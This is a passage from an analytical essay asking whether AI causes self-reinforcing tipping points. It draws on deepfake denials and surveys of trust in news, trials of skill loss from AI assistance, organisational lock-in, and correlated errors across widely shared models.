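Lower trust could lead people to collect either less evidence or better evidence. A freelance photographer who can't sell pictures because editors doubt them may give up. But a photographer whose editor asks for proof may keep the original files, film from two angles and bring a second witness. In that case, lower trust would improve the evidence, which would weaken the feedback loop. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article on the International Criminal Court, points out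 that a false denial can be useful without persuading the judges, because it can delay a case and force both sides into expensive disputes between experts. Honest evidence could then become less worthwhile to collect even if people still believed it.

A single exposure also can't show whether a loss of trust reinforces itself. Ternovski and colleagues measured the first fall in trust after a warning, but no participant stayed in the experiment long enough for that fall to cause another. Repeating the warning would not be enough either, since repeated warnings from outside can lower trust without any feedback.

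Still, experiments with repeated exposure would help establish how much damage a steady stream of warnings and denials could do. Suppose each warning lowers trust by 5 points. If a fifth of that loss remains when the next warning arrives, the total loss never exceeds 6.25 points. If four fifths remain, it approaches 25 points. Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how fast the effect fades, and they think people might grow used to deepfakes and react less. Grohmann and colleagues raise a similar question about false denials. Repeated denials might help a politician more and more, or there might be a "turning point" after which people stop believing the politician, which would limit the liar's dividend.

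One experiment did follow people for longer. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, who answered questions three times in a week in 2021 and saw either genuine or manipulated videos of a politician. The manipulated videos damaged the politicians' reputations even when viewers realised the videos were fake. But this result concerns politicians' reputations rather than trust in genuine recordings, so it does not show whether a general suspicion of video builds up or fades.

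A better test would let the feedback loop run over many rounds. Centola and colleagues' naming game showed a threshold because players met many times and each choice affected later ones. In a similar game, some players could pay to record events, others could pay to forge recordings, and the rest could earn money by judging correctly what happened. Recorders would earn more when judges believed them. Researchers could lower the price of forgery step by step to see whether honest recording declined smoothly or collapsed. They could then raise the price again to see whether recorders came back at the same price at which they had left.

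## Field evidence on trust in recordings and news

The experiments on false denials lasted minutes or days. People outside the laboratory encounter real denials and fakes over years, so field records could show whether distrust leads to more distrust. The available records come from one study of wartime Sudan, long-running surveys of trust in news, and documented cases in politics and the courts.

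### Suspicion in wartime Sudan

War broke out in Sudan in April 2023 between the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group whose leader is known as Hemedti. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) examined how users of X (formerly Twitter) reacted to two recordings from the war, one genuine and one fake.

The genuine recording was a leaked conversation in which the politician Mubarak Ardol expressed damaging views about the 2018 revolution. In July 2023 Ardol claimed that AI had produced it. Mohamed labelled 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement and found that 91.4% rejected the claim and 1.9% accepted it. The fake was a voice recording in which al-Burhan appeared to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted it in March 2024. Of 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust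 of the post and 9.4% expressed trust.

So most commenters were right both times, but not because they could detect AI. About 10% of the reasons they gave for distrusting the fake mentioned AI, while 37% concerned Gould's reputation or motives. Another 16% came from people who accepted the recording as real and argued only with Gould's description of it. Commenters on Ardol's statement did discuss the technology, and many thought the recording's overlapping voices, local jargon and inside jokes were too complex for the AI of the time. Mohamed concludes that political loyalty mattered more than skill at spotting fakes, and that a better fake from a source people liked might succeed.

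People trusted genuine footage less when many of them wanted it to be false. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti was dead and that any later video of him was AI-generated. Deepfake detection contradicted the rumour, but notable politicians repeated it. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, surveyed 378 people who had seen a later video of him. Only 52.6% believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

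That figure concerns one man, and a third of the people Beam Reports asked had felt happy at the news of his death. The study gives no general rate at which Sudanese people reject genuine video, because Mohamed lists an authentic post for comparison but reports no results for it. Popular comments on X also overrepresent people with strong opinions, as Mohamed acknowledges.

The study is more informative about how suspicion spreads. AI-made disinformation was still rare in Sudanese feeds, so widespread doubt did not require many fakes. When Ardol denied his recording, he said it was now easy to imitate even the voices of the dead, an apparent reference to the Hemedti rumour. One false claim of fakery had supplied an argument for the next. A self-reinforcing cycle of distrust needs links like this, but here the process stopped because hardly any commenters believed him.

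Sudan's weak institutions do little to limit the effects of fake recordings. Members of the public made a fake recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians, and national television promoted it even though others had already identified it as AI-made. Only one Sudanese organisation belongs to Meta's fact-checking programme, and its corrections reach fewer people than the fakes do. Many Sudanese accuse fact-checkers of bias. The law threatens prison or flogging for online falsehoods that "diminish the prestige of the state", which makes it more useful against critics than against forgers. Disputes over whether a recording is genuine can therefore continue in Sudan, whereas a court or respected broadcaster might eventually settle them elsewhere. But trust in Sudanese media was low long before deepfakes, so the study can't show how much AI has added to the doubt.

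### What the surveys of trust in news show

The longest-running surveys measure trust in news organisations, not recordings. They are still relevant because someone who can no longer judge a video by eye has to rely on whoever published it.

In the 1970s, between 68% and 72% of Americans trusted the mass media to report fully, accurately and fairly, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* Gallup did not ask again until 1997, when the share was 53%. It rose to 55% in 1998 and 1999, then fell to 28% in 2025. The average loss was about one point a year, but 12 points were lost between 2020 and 2025. In 2026 the share rose to 33%.

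Trust looks flatter in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, an annual international survey. ECO's *Confiança nas notícias a nível global atinge nível mais baixo* (2026) reports that 37% of people worldwide trusted the news in 2026, the lowest figure since the series began. But the figure was 48% in 2015 and 38% in 2020, so nearly all of the net decline came in those five years. The survey has added countries since 2015, so the first and latest figures are hard to compare. Trust moved much more in some countries than it did worldwide, falling in a single year by ten points in the Philippines and nine in Ireland.

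In the United States, the same Reuters Institute survey put trust at 25%, down five points in a year. Gallup found a rise of five points over a similar period, and Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) found a rise of six, to 62%. The levels differ because the Reuters Institute asks whether people trust most news most of the time, while Pew counts anyone with at least some trust in information from national news organisations. The surveys also took place months apart. None of the three series shows the clear break that a tipping point would produce.

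An average can hide such a break, however. These are Pew Research Center's figures for trust in national news organisations, in per cent, with each party's group including people who lean towards it:

| | Feb 2016 | July 2019 | June 2021 | March 2025 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 76 | 75 | 58 | 67 | 56 | 62 |
| Republicans | 70 | 64 | 35 | 53 | 44 | 50 |
| Democrats | 83 | 86 | 78 | 81 | 69 | 73 |

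Between July 2019 and June 2021, trust fell by 29 points among Republicans and 8 among Democrats, so the national drop of 17 points hid a large difference between the parties. A national average can hide a change in a smaller group even more. If trust fell from 70% to 20% in a tenth of the population and stayed the same in the rest, the average would fall by only five points, no more than these surveys show in an ordinary year.

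Average trust can also decline steadily when trust within each group collapses suddenly. Suppose a country has ten groups of equal size, and trust within each drops from 70% to 20% in a single year, but in a different year for each group. The national figure then falls by five points a year for ten years. A steady national decline could therefore reflect either a series of tipping points or gradual change within each group, and only separate figures for each group could show which.

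Republican trust in the media collapsed, then partly recovered. Pew Research Center found that by March 2025 it had regained 18 of the 29 points it had lost. In Gallup's stricter survey, it rose from 8% in 2025 (Axios, *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum*, 2025) to 22% a year later (Fischer, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, 2026). Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the national rise mainly to Republicans. These figures don't suggest that low trust sustains itself, but they can't rule it out, because nobody knows what caused the recovery. If the cause was the change of president in January 2025, trust rose because outside conditions changed, and it might otherwise have stayed low.

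AI is also unlikely to have caused the original fall. Most of it came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the national figure fell only from 61% to 59% between August 2022 and September 2024.

### False denials and elections

Public figures were calling genuine recordings fake before convincing deepfakes existed. The Brennan Center lists a former Spanish foreign minister who dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and an American mayor, Jim Fouts, who called tapes of his derogatory remarks "phony". AI has given people a better excuse for such denials. In 2023 an Indian politician insisted that AI had generated embarrassing audio clips of him, although research teams agreed that at least one of the clips was authentic. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of the crowd at a rally for his opponent, Kamala Harris.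 Thousands of people attended the rally, and other photographs showed the same crowd.

Litigants have also tried to dismiss evidence as possible deepfakes. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who was charged over the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, claimed that the evidence against him was deepfaked. A jury convicted him. Tesla's lawyers argued that a court should disregard Elon Musk's past remarks on the safety of self-driving cars because they could be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument and took steps to have Musk questioned under oath.

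These are mostly failed denials, partly because a false denial enters the record only after someone exposes it. The Brennan Center points out that politicians with good reputations have the most to gain from false denials, since an accusation that seems out of character is easier to deny. Ardol already had a bad reputation with some commenters, who wrote that they had known what he was like for years and did not need the recording.

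Before the 2024 elections, many people expected deepfakes to do serious damage. In an August 2023 YouGov poll, 85% of Americans said they were concerned about misleading deepfakes, and the Brennan Center quotes a headline predicting that deepfakes would "Wreak Havoc" on the presidential race. A warning came a month after the poll, when a fake recording of a Slovak party leader discussing how to rig an election spread widely.

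The evidence from the 2024 elections was milder. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes that *Wired* had collected from that year's elections (*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, 2024). Half were not meant to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. Forgers could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated, but Meta was assessing its own platforms, and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates.

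These counts weaken the forecast of a flood of fakes. They are less relevant to the trust loop because they count forgeries, not cases where someone wrongly dismissed a genuine recording. They also predate the text-to-video systems of 2025.

### How well the responses work

Forensic software that looks for traces of forgery could dampen the harm, but it is unreliable. The Brennan Center puts the accuracy of the best detectors well above 90% on known deepfakes and lower on fakes made with new methods. Forgers can also mislead detectors with invisible edits. Because detectors improve while a given video stays the same, it tends to become easier to tell whether an old recording is real. This helps historians more than voters, who may have only a week to decide.

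*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detection, which is judging whether a file looks fake, from provenance, which is establishing where it came from. A camera that records provenance computes a short fingerprint of the image, signs it with a secret key stored in the device, and attaches the signature to the file along with details such as the time and place. Anyone can check the signature against the maker's public key. If somebody crops or brightens the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches, which reveals the change. Camera makers such as Canon, Leica and Nikon support a common standard for these records, as do Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and the Associated Press.

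The record survives only if every program that handles the file preserves it. It is lost when a social media site compresses a video and discards the attached data, or when someone takes a screenshot. The copy then looks exactly like a recording that nobody ever signed. A signature that survives can show that a particular camera took a picture, but not that the scene was unstaged or the caption true.

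Signing recordings can harm people who don't sign theirs. In the earlier example of the minister and the bribe, 50 recordings were genuine and 45 were fake, which left a viewer 53% sure of his guilt. Suppose witnesses now sign 80% of the genuine recordings and forgers can't copy the signatures. A signed recording is then close to proof. But only 10 unsigned recordings are genuine, against the same 45 fakes, so a viewer who sees an unsigned one should be only about 18% sure of his guilt. Signing therefore gives viewers more reason to believe a press agency with new cameras, but less reason to believe a villager who films a massacre on an old phone.

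Platform labels have a similar side effect. If a platform correctly labelled 60% of the fakes in the original example, belief in an unlabelled recording would rise from 53% to 74%. That helps honest witnesses, but it also makes the unlabelled fakes more convincing. Labels are also less common where platforms invest less. Sudanese fact-checkers told Mohamed that X cooperates with them less than Meta and YouTube do. Hidden watermarks in AI-made files could make labelling automatic, but Ferrara (2026) notes in *The Generative AI Paradox* that people can remove or weaken them and that some generators never add them.

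Courts are better protected because they seldom accept a recording on its own. In US federal courts, the side that offers a recording must give enough evidence for a jury to find that it is genuine, for instance by calling a witness who was present. The committee that drafts these rules has also considered a special test for suspected deepfakes. The side alleging fakery would first have to support the allegation, and only then would the other side have to show that the recording was probably genuine. Without that first step, guilty defendants could make genuine evidence harder to use just by claiming it was fake.

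Businesses have learned to make a similar shift from judging the recording to checking its source. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined a video meeting with what looked like senior colleagues and authorised large transfers. Fraudsters had fabricated the meeting from public video and voice recordings. A call to a colleague's known number would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the fake was. Ferrara calls the burden of such checks an "epistemic tax". If it grew large enough, people might supply honest evidence less often, as the trust loop requires. But Ferrara argues from illustrative cases and does not measure the tax.

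Relying on the source of a news video means believing it because a careful outlet has checked it. This has become harder because clips on social media and video networks often appear without their source, and the Reuters Institute found in 2026 that these networks had overtaken publishers' own sites, apps and television as the main route to news. The Brennan Center warns that if an outlet publishes one deepfake by mistake, later false denials of its genuine footage become more believable.

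A sceptic can reply that all these responses mainly help people who already trust institutions. A signature from the Associated Press proves that a picture came from the agency, but people who think the agency invents news don't doubt where its pictures come from. Such a signature would help the 22% of Republicans who trust the mass media, but many of the others would not benefit.

The reply is right about signatures from newsrooms, but people who distrust one institution often trust another. Pew Research Center found that 69% of Republicans had at least some trust in local news organisations, compared with 50% for national ones. A local station could therefore vouch for footage to viewers who would ignore a national network. A signature from a camera requires trust only in the device and its maker. Commenters in Sudan judged Ardol's recording by his voice, slang and reputation, without needing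 any institution. Such knowledge helped less with Hemedti, because most people knew him only from the screen and many of them wanted to believe he was dead.

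## Trials and records of lost skill and institutional dependence

Surveys have tracked trust in the news for decades, through falls and partial recoveries, but there is no comparable record for skills that people hand over to AI. Researchers have tested pupils, programmers and doctors soon after they lost access to AI, but few have tested them again later to see whether the skill returned. Those later tests are needed to establish a tipping point, because deskilling that reverses with practice has not passed one.

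### Pupils and programmers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. Some practised maths with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of solutions, and a third group had no AI. Compared with the group without AI, practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. But in exams without AI, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than the group that had never used it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of this loss.

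The pupils were still learning the material, so the 17% may reflect learning that never happened. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of an ability someone already had, and describes it as the easiest such harm to reverse, at least in principle, because people can go back to practising. Pupils who never learned the material would have no earlier skill to recover.

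The trial's main results don't show whether the GPT Base pupils later caught up. *The enrichment paradox*, which fits its model of skill loss to this trial, describes the pupils who kept practising with GPT Tutor as having "recovered fully". But the two groups used their tools at the same time, and the GPT Tutor pupils largely avoided the loss rather than recovering from it.

Programmers show a similar gap. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a software library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, and everyone then took a quiz without it. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had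 made more errors and had to fix them.

Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who mainly had it write or fix their code averaged below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things averaged at least 65%. But only two to seven people followed each pattern of use, and they chose it themselves, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had AI in a sidebar. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others, and they skipped more problems. But the researchers had excluded anyone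 who solved fewer than three of the first 12, which removed weak solvers mainly from the group without AI. When they repeated the trial and screened everyone with an unaided pretest, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically reliable.

All these programmers and problem-solvers took the test in the same session in which they lost access to the AI, so some of the drop may come from annoyance or a change of pace that would pass within the hour.

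In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, some with an AI agent that edited the code itself and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group built more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had to extend their games using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, but only because it started from better code, and it did worse once the researchers accounted for that.

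Delayed tests give mixed results. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial by Barcaui in which people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), people who had AI during a learning session did better on an unaided test and kept a smaller advantage a week later, but they were also more likely to break the rules on the first test. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a record of 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. Their homework scores rose after they adopted AI, but their closed-book exam scores fell, and their later entrance exam results were worse too. The pupils chose whether to adopt AI, so the researchers estimated its effect without a randomised comparison.

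It takes at least two tests, with ordinary practice in between, to show whether people are recovering, so a single delayed test isn't enough. Suppose pupils who used AI score 50 on the day they lose access to it, and pupils who never had it score 60. Both groups then study without AI for a month and take a second test. If the AI group scored 62 and the other group 65, the gap would be closing. If the AI group still scored 50 while the other group scored 65, the AI group would be stuck, as it would be after a tipping point.

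### Doctors and pilots

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who already had the skill, with nearly 28 years of experience on average. In late 2021 their four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared the detection of adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

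| Examinations without AI | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | −21% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 | −20% |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 | +2% |

Only the first change was statistically significant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which collects the published objections to the study, calls this "difficult to square with genuine skill loss". That objection is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per examination fell by about as much as the detection rate, but the study was too small to settle whether that fall was real. The data were compatible with anything from a slight rise to a drop of over 40%.

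A bigger problem is the workload. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The patients also differed, although adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged.

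Even on days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. Rushed examinations would explain both drops, and so would deskilling if the AI made up for only part of the lost skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by contrast, reports no decline in detection in rooms without AI at a single centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered three years and 4,712 matched patients. If deskilling reinforced itself, three years of exposure should have done more damage than three months. But this study was also observational, and the centre may have differed from the Polish ones in ways that protected its doctors' skills.

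Neither study tested recovery. The Polish centres never withdrew the AI, so doctors who examined patients without it on one day used it again on another.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for far longer. In 2014 the psychologists Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler and their colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. *The enrichment paradox* reports that 38% to 44% failed basic tests of awareness, which would be six or seven of the 16. It treats the lower figure as a 38% loss of skill, assuming that nearly all the pilots could once have passed. Nobody retested them after they had practised.

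### Programmers' questions on Stack Overflow

The evidence on shared knowledge comes mostly from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared it with sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect, including Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to these sites. New and experienced users cut back by similar amounts, and votes on posts showed no clear change in quality, so the site lost more than repetitive questions from beginners.

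Kallel and El Louadi report that activity has continued to fall, to levels last seen years earlier. Their alternative explanation is that the reasoning has moved to private chats, which a count of posts on one site can't rule out.

If programmers still work problems out in private, as in the rival reading, their own skills may be intact, so the decline is poor evidence of deskilling. But other people with the same problem can't use those private answers, so shared knowledge would still shrink unless AI companies learn from the chats and pass on what they learn.

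Stack Overflow's decline may have reinforced itself. Fewer questions give experts less reason to visit, and fewer experts means fewer good answers to attract questions. But AI was improving and gaining users throughout the decline, so activity may have fallen only because AI use grew. To show that the loop was at work, researchers would have to find a fall larger than the growth of AI use can explain. They would also learn a lot by seeing whether programmers who lost access to AI for a long period returned to the site.

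### How exit becomes harder

A person who regrets relying on AI can start practising again right away, but an organisation may no longer have anyone to do the work. This usually happens through a series of decisions that each make sense at the time.

**Staff departures.** Suppose an insurer has 100 claims assessors, and a tenth of its assessors leave each year. It buys an AI system that handles most claims, and it stops hiring. After five years 59 assessors remain, and after ten years 35. If the insurer would need 60 to cope without the AI, it loses that ability in the fifth year, possibly without anyone noticing, because the AI is still working. This is a threshold but not a tipping point, because assessors leave at the same rate before and after it. The process becomes self-reinforcing only if the shortage of assessors makes the insurer hand more work to the AI, which further reduces its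 reason to hire.

**Training stops.** New assessors used to learn on simple claims, which the AI now handles. If the insurer starts hiring again, it will have skilled work but no easy work for beginners to learn on. Fan cites economic models of this problem and early evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer junior staff. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. A firm that stops training can hire experienced people from its competitors for a while, but not once most firms have stopped training too.

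A workforce's skills can also change as newcomers replace older workers, even if no individual's habits change. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the practice records of competitive programmers and found that newer cohorts practise in a style consistent with help from AI. Established users adopting AI did not explain the difference. The paper does not claim that AI caused the difference.

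**Records and procedures change.** An insurance assessor used to write down why she rejected a claim, and newcomers could learn from the file. They can't if the file holds only the AI's score. The insurer may also promise customers a decision within an hour, a deadline no human team could meet. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, respondents reported reading documentation less often when they work with AI, which gives firms less reason to write it for people. The students whom Balepur and colleagues tested had trouble answering questions about code they had submitted minutes earlier, and a company could have the same trouble with the software it runs on.

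Long contracts can make it expensive to stop using AI. An insurer that signs a five-year contract pays for the AI even if it stops using it, so going back to human assessors means paying for both. If the supplier stores the claims history in its own format, the insurer may also have to pay to get its data out.

Each of these steps makes leaving harder, but some organisations still turn back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that cutting costs had hurt quality, and the company began recruiting people again. It did so while plenty of people still had customer service experience, and the job did not take long to learn. A hospital that had stopped training surgeons in a specialty for 15 years would find it much harder to rebuild that skill.

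Aviation limits the problem by requiring practice. Airline pilots must return to the simulator regularly for training and checks, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let them fly by hand more often. The results from the 747 simulator suggest that, besides flying by hand, pilots need to practise navigating and diagnosing faults without the automation, since those were the skills that had declined.

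### Outages as natural tests

An organisation rarely finds out how much it depends on AI until the AI stops working. An outage is therefore a natural test of dependence, and repeated outages would also show whether that dependence is changing. If a clinic completes 90% of its usual work during one outage and 60% during a similar one a year later, its ability to cope without AI has declined. Normal output figures would not show this, because they measure the clinic and the AI together.

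In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT, which stayed unavailable there for about four weeks. This created a rough, unplanned test of how people work after losing access to AI. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the coding output of Italian programmers with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. They first estimated that output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. But the use of tools for getting around the ban also rose, so the recovery may not mean that programmers had readjusted to working without AI. In a larger analysis the following year, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code under the ban, while experienced ones did less routine work. The programmers had used ChatGPT for only a few months, too short a time for much skill to fade.

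The accounting researchers Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao studied ChatGPT outages and found that share trading fell during them, especially in companies that had just released news. This shows that investors relied on the tool, but not that they had lost any ability, because many could have waited for it to come back.

Short outages can understate dependence when people postpone the work, and overstate it when people who could manage without AI have had no time to reorganise. Planned outages avoid some of these errors. The Polish centres in effect held one every time they switched off the AI for a day, which let Budzyń and colleagues measure unaided detection. Any organisation could do the same for a day each month and record the results.

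### Applying the three tests

The first test for a tipping point requires a measured reinforcing feedback that outweighs the damping ones. Several of the trials measured one half of such a loop, in which using AI lowers unaided performance, but none measured the other half, in which lower skill leads people to use more AI. Two findings come close to the missing half. The students in the web game experiment preferred the agent even though they said they understood their code less. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Both findings show that AI is hard to give up, but not that it gets harder as skill declines.

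There is also evidence that changes to a tool's design can weaken the first half of the loop. GPT Tutor is one example. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested another, an assistant that prompted people to reflect on how they were using it. On a later unaided test, those people scored close to the group without AI.

The second test requires two different states under the same conditions, which none of these studies found. The groups in the trials differed because the researchers gave them different tools. The Polish and single-centre colonoscopy studies had different results, but they were done in different hospitals with different patients.

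The limited data on amount of use suggest that harm is adoption-proportional, rising in step with use. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), researchers varied the price of AI help with logic puzzles. People without AI improved their score rate by 1.95 from the first phase to the last, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. However, the statistical support was weak, and comparing three groups could not reveal a threshold at heavier use.

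The third test is whether recovery follows a different path from decline. It has the least evidence, because hardly anyone has measured recovery. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work for periods with and without AI. If the period without AI lasted until detection rates stopped changing, the trial would show whether the doctors returned to their old level or settled at a lower one. A lower level would be the first direct sign of hysteresis in a human skill lost to AI.

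## Simultaneous failure of widely shared models

Correlated failure occurs when many systems fail at once because they share a model, supplier or data source. For example, if an insurer that can no longer assess claims by hand loses its AI, its customers can still go to a competitor, unless the competitor uses the same AI. Deskilling takes years, but a correlated failure can happen within minutes and doesn't require a feedback loop.

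### Many small risks and one large one

Imagine 100 hospitals, each with a 1% chance that its AI will fail in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k hospitals fail is

C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k hospitals out of 100. Adding this up from k = 10 gives a chance of about 8 in 100 million that ten or more fail in the same year.

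Now suppose all 100 hospitals buy from one supplier, and a tenth of each hospital's risk comes from faults that would stop all of them. Each year there is a 0.1% chance of such a fault, and each hospital also has a 0.9% chance of failing alone. Each hospital's total risk is still about 1% (1 − 0.999 × 0.991).

| | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each hospital | 1% | 1% |
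| Average number of failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 40% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | 8 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Failures on that scale have become about 13,000 times more likely, and when the shared fault occurs, all 100 hospitals fail. Past records would give little warning, because ten years of data would have only about a 1% chance of including a shared fault, and years with no failures would be slightly more common than before.

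When one of 100 hospitals fails, the others can take its patients, but if all 100 fail at once, the patients have nowhere to go, so the harm grows faster than the number of failures.

### Why firms choose the same algorithm

Farmers who all plant the same variety of a crop can lose everything to one disease. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan borrowed the term "monoculture" from farming in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They showed that, even if nothing breaks down, each firm can gain by adopting the same accurate algorithm although all of them would do better with less accurate judgements made independently.

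A small example with invented numbers shows why. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, and only one applicant is excellent. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. An algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, so it is more accurate. The other two applicants are equally good, and their order is random. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her:

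| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 41% | 38% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both firms use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring her, compared with 41% if both had kept their own evaluators. If the first firm overlooks her, the second firm's own evaluator finds her 65% of the time, while the algorithm, which has already ranked her too low, finds her only 50% of the time.

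Applicants are affected too, because someone a shared algorithm ranks last has no second chance elsewhere. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), later work by Peng and Garg found that monoculture can help applicants find suitable matches but makes outcomes more variable for those already at high risk.

The average loss from relying on shared models may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market where firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare". This result is reassuring about the quality of hiring, but it does not cover a rare fault that stops every firm at once.

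### How often different models make the same mistake

The hospitals could buy from different suppliers, but this helps only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes. Researchers often measure the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Averaging n equally accurate estimates whose errors have correlation ρ is as good as averaging

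n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten estimates and ρ = 0.68, that is about 1.4. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports roughly this figure for ten forecasting agents that ran on the same model. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, while one agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time.

Using different models gives limited protection against simultaneous errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities that are hard to look up. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of estimates would be worth only about 1.7.

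Larger models from competing companies also err together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. A surprising event makes sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, so a fair comparison would need people to answer the same questions.

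Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The average correlation between pairs of models can understate the chance that all of them fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of them, or about 3%. If each model had been wrong on a fifth of questions, independently of the others, all 15 would have been wrong on about 3 questions in 100 billion. The paper found that even a standard formula that accounts for the measured correlation predicts far too few joint failures.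 Banks had the same problem with models of mortgage defaults, which fitted ordinary times much better than a crisis.

### Why better models may err more alike

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlapped more as the models became more capable, after allowing for how often they would agree by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found more overlap among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same basic design.

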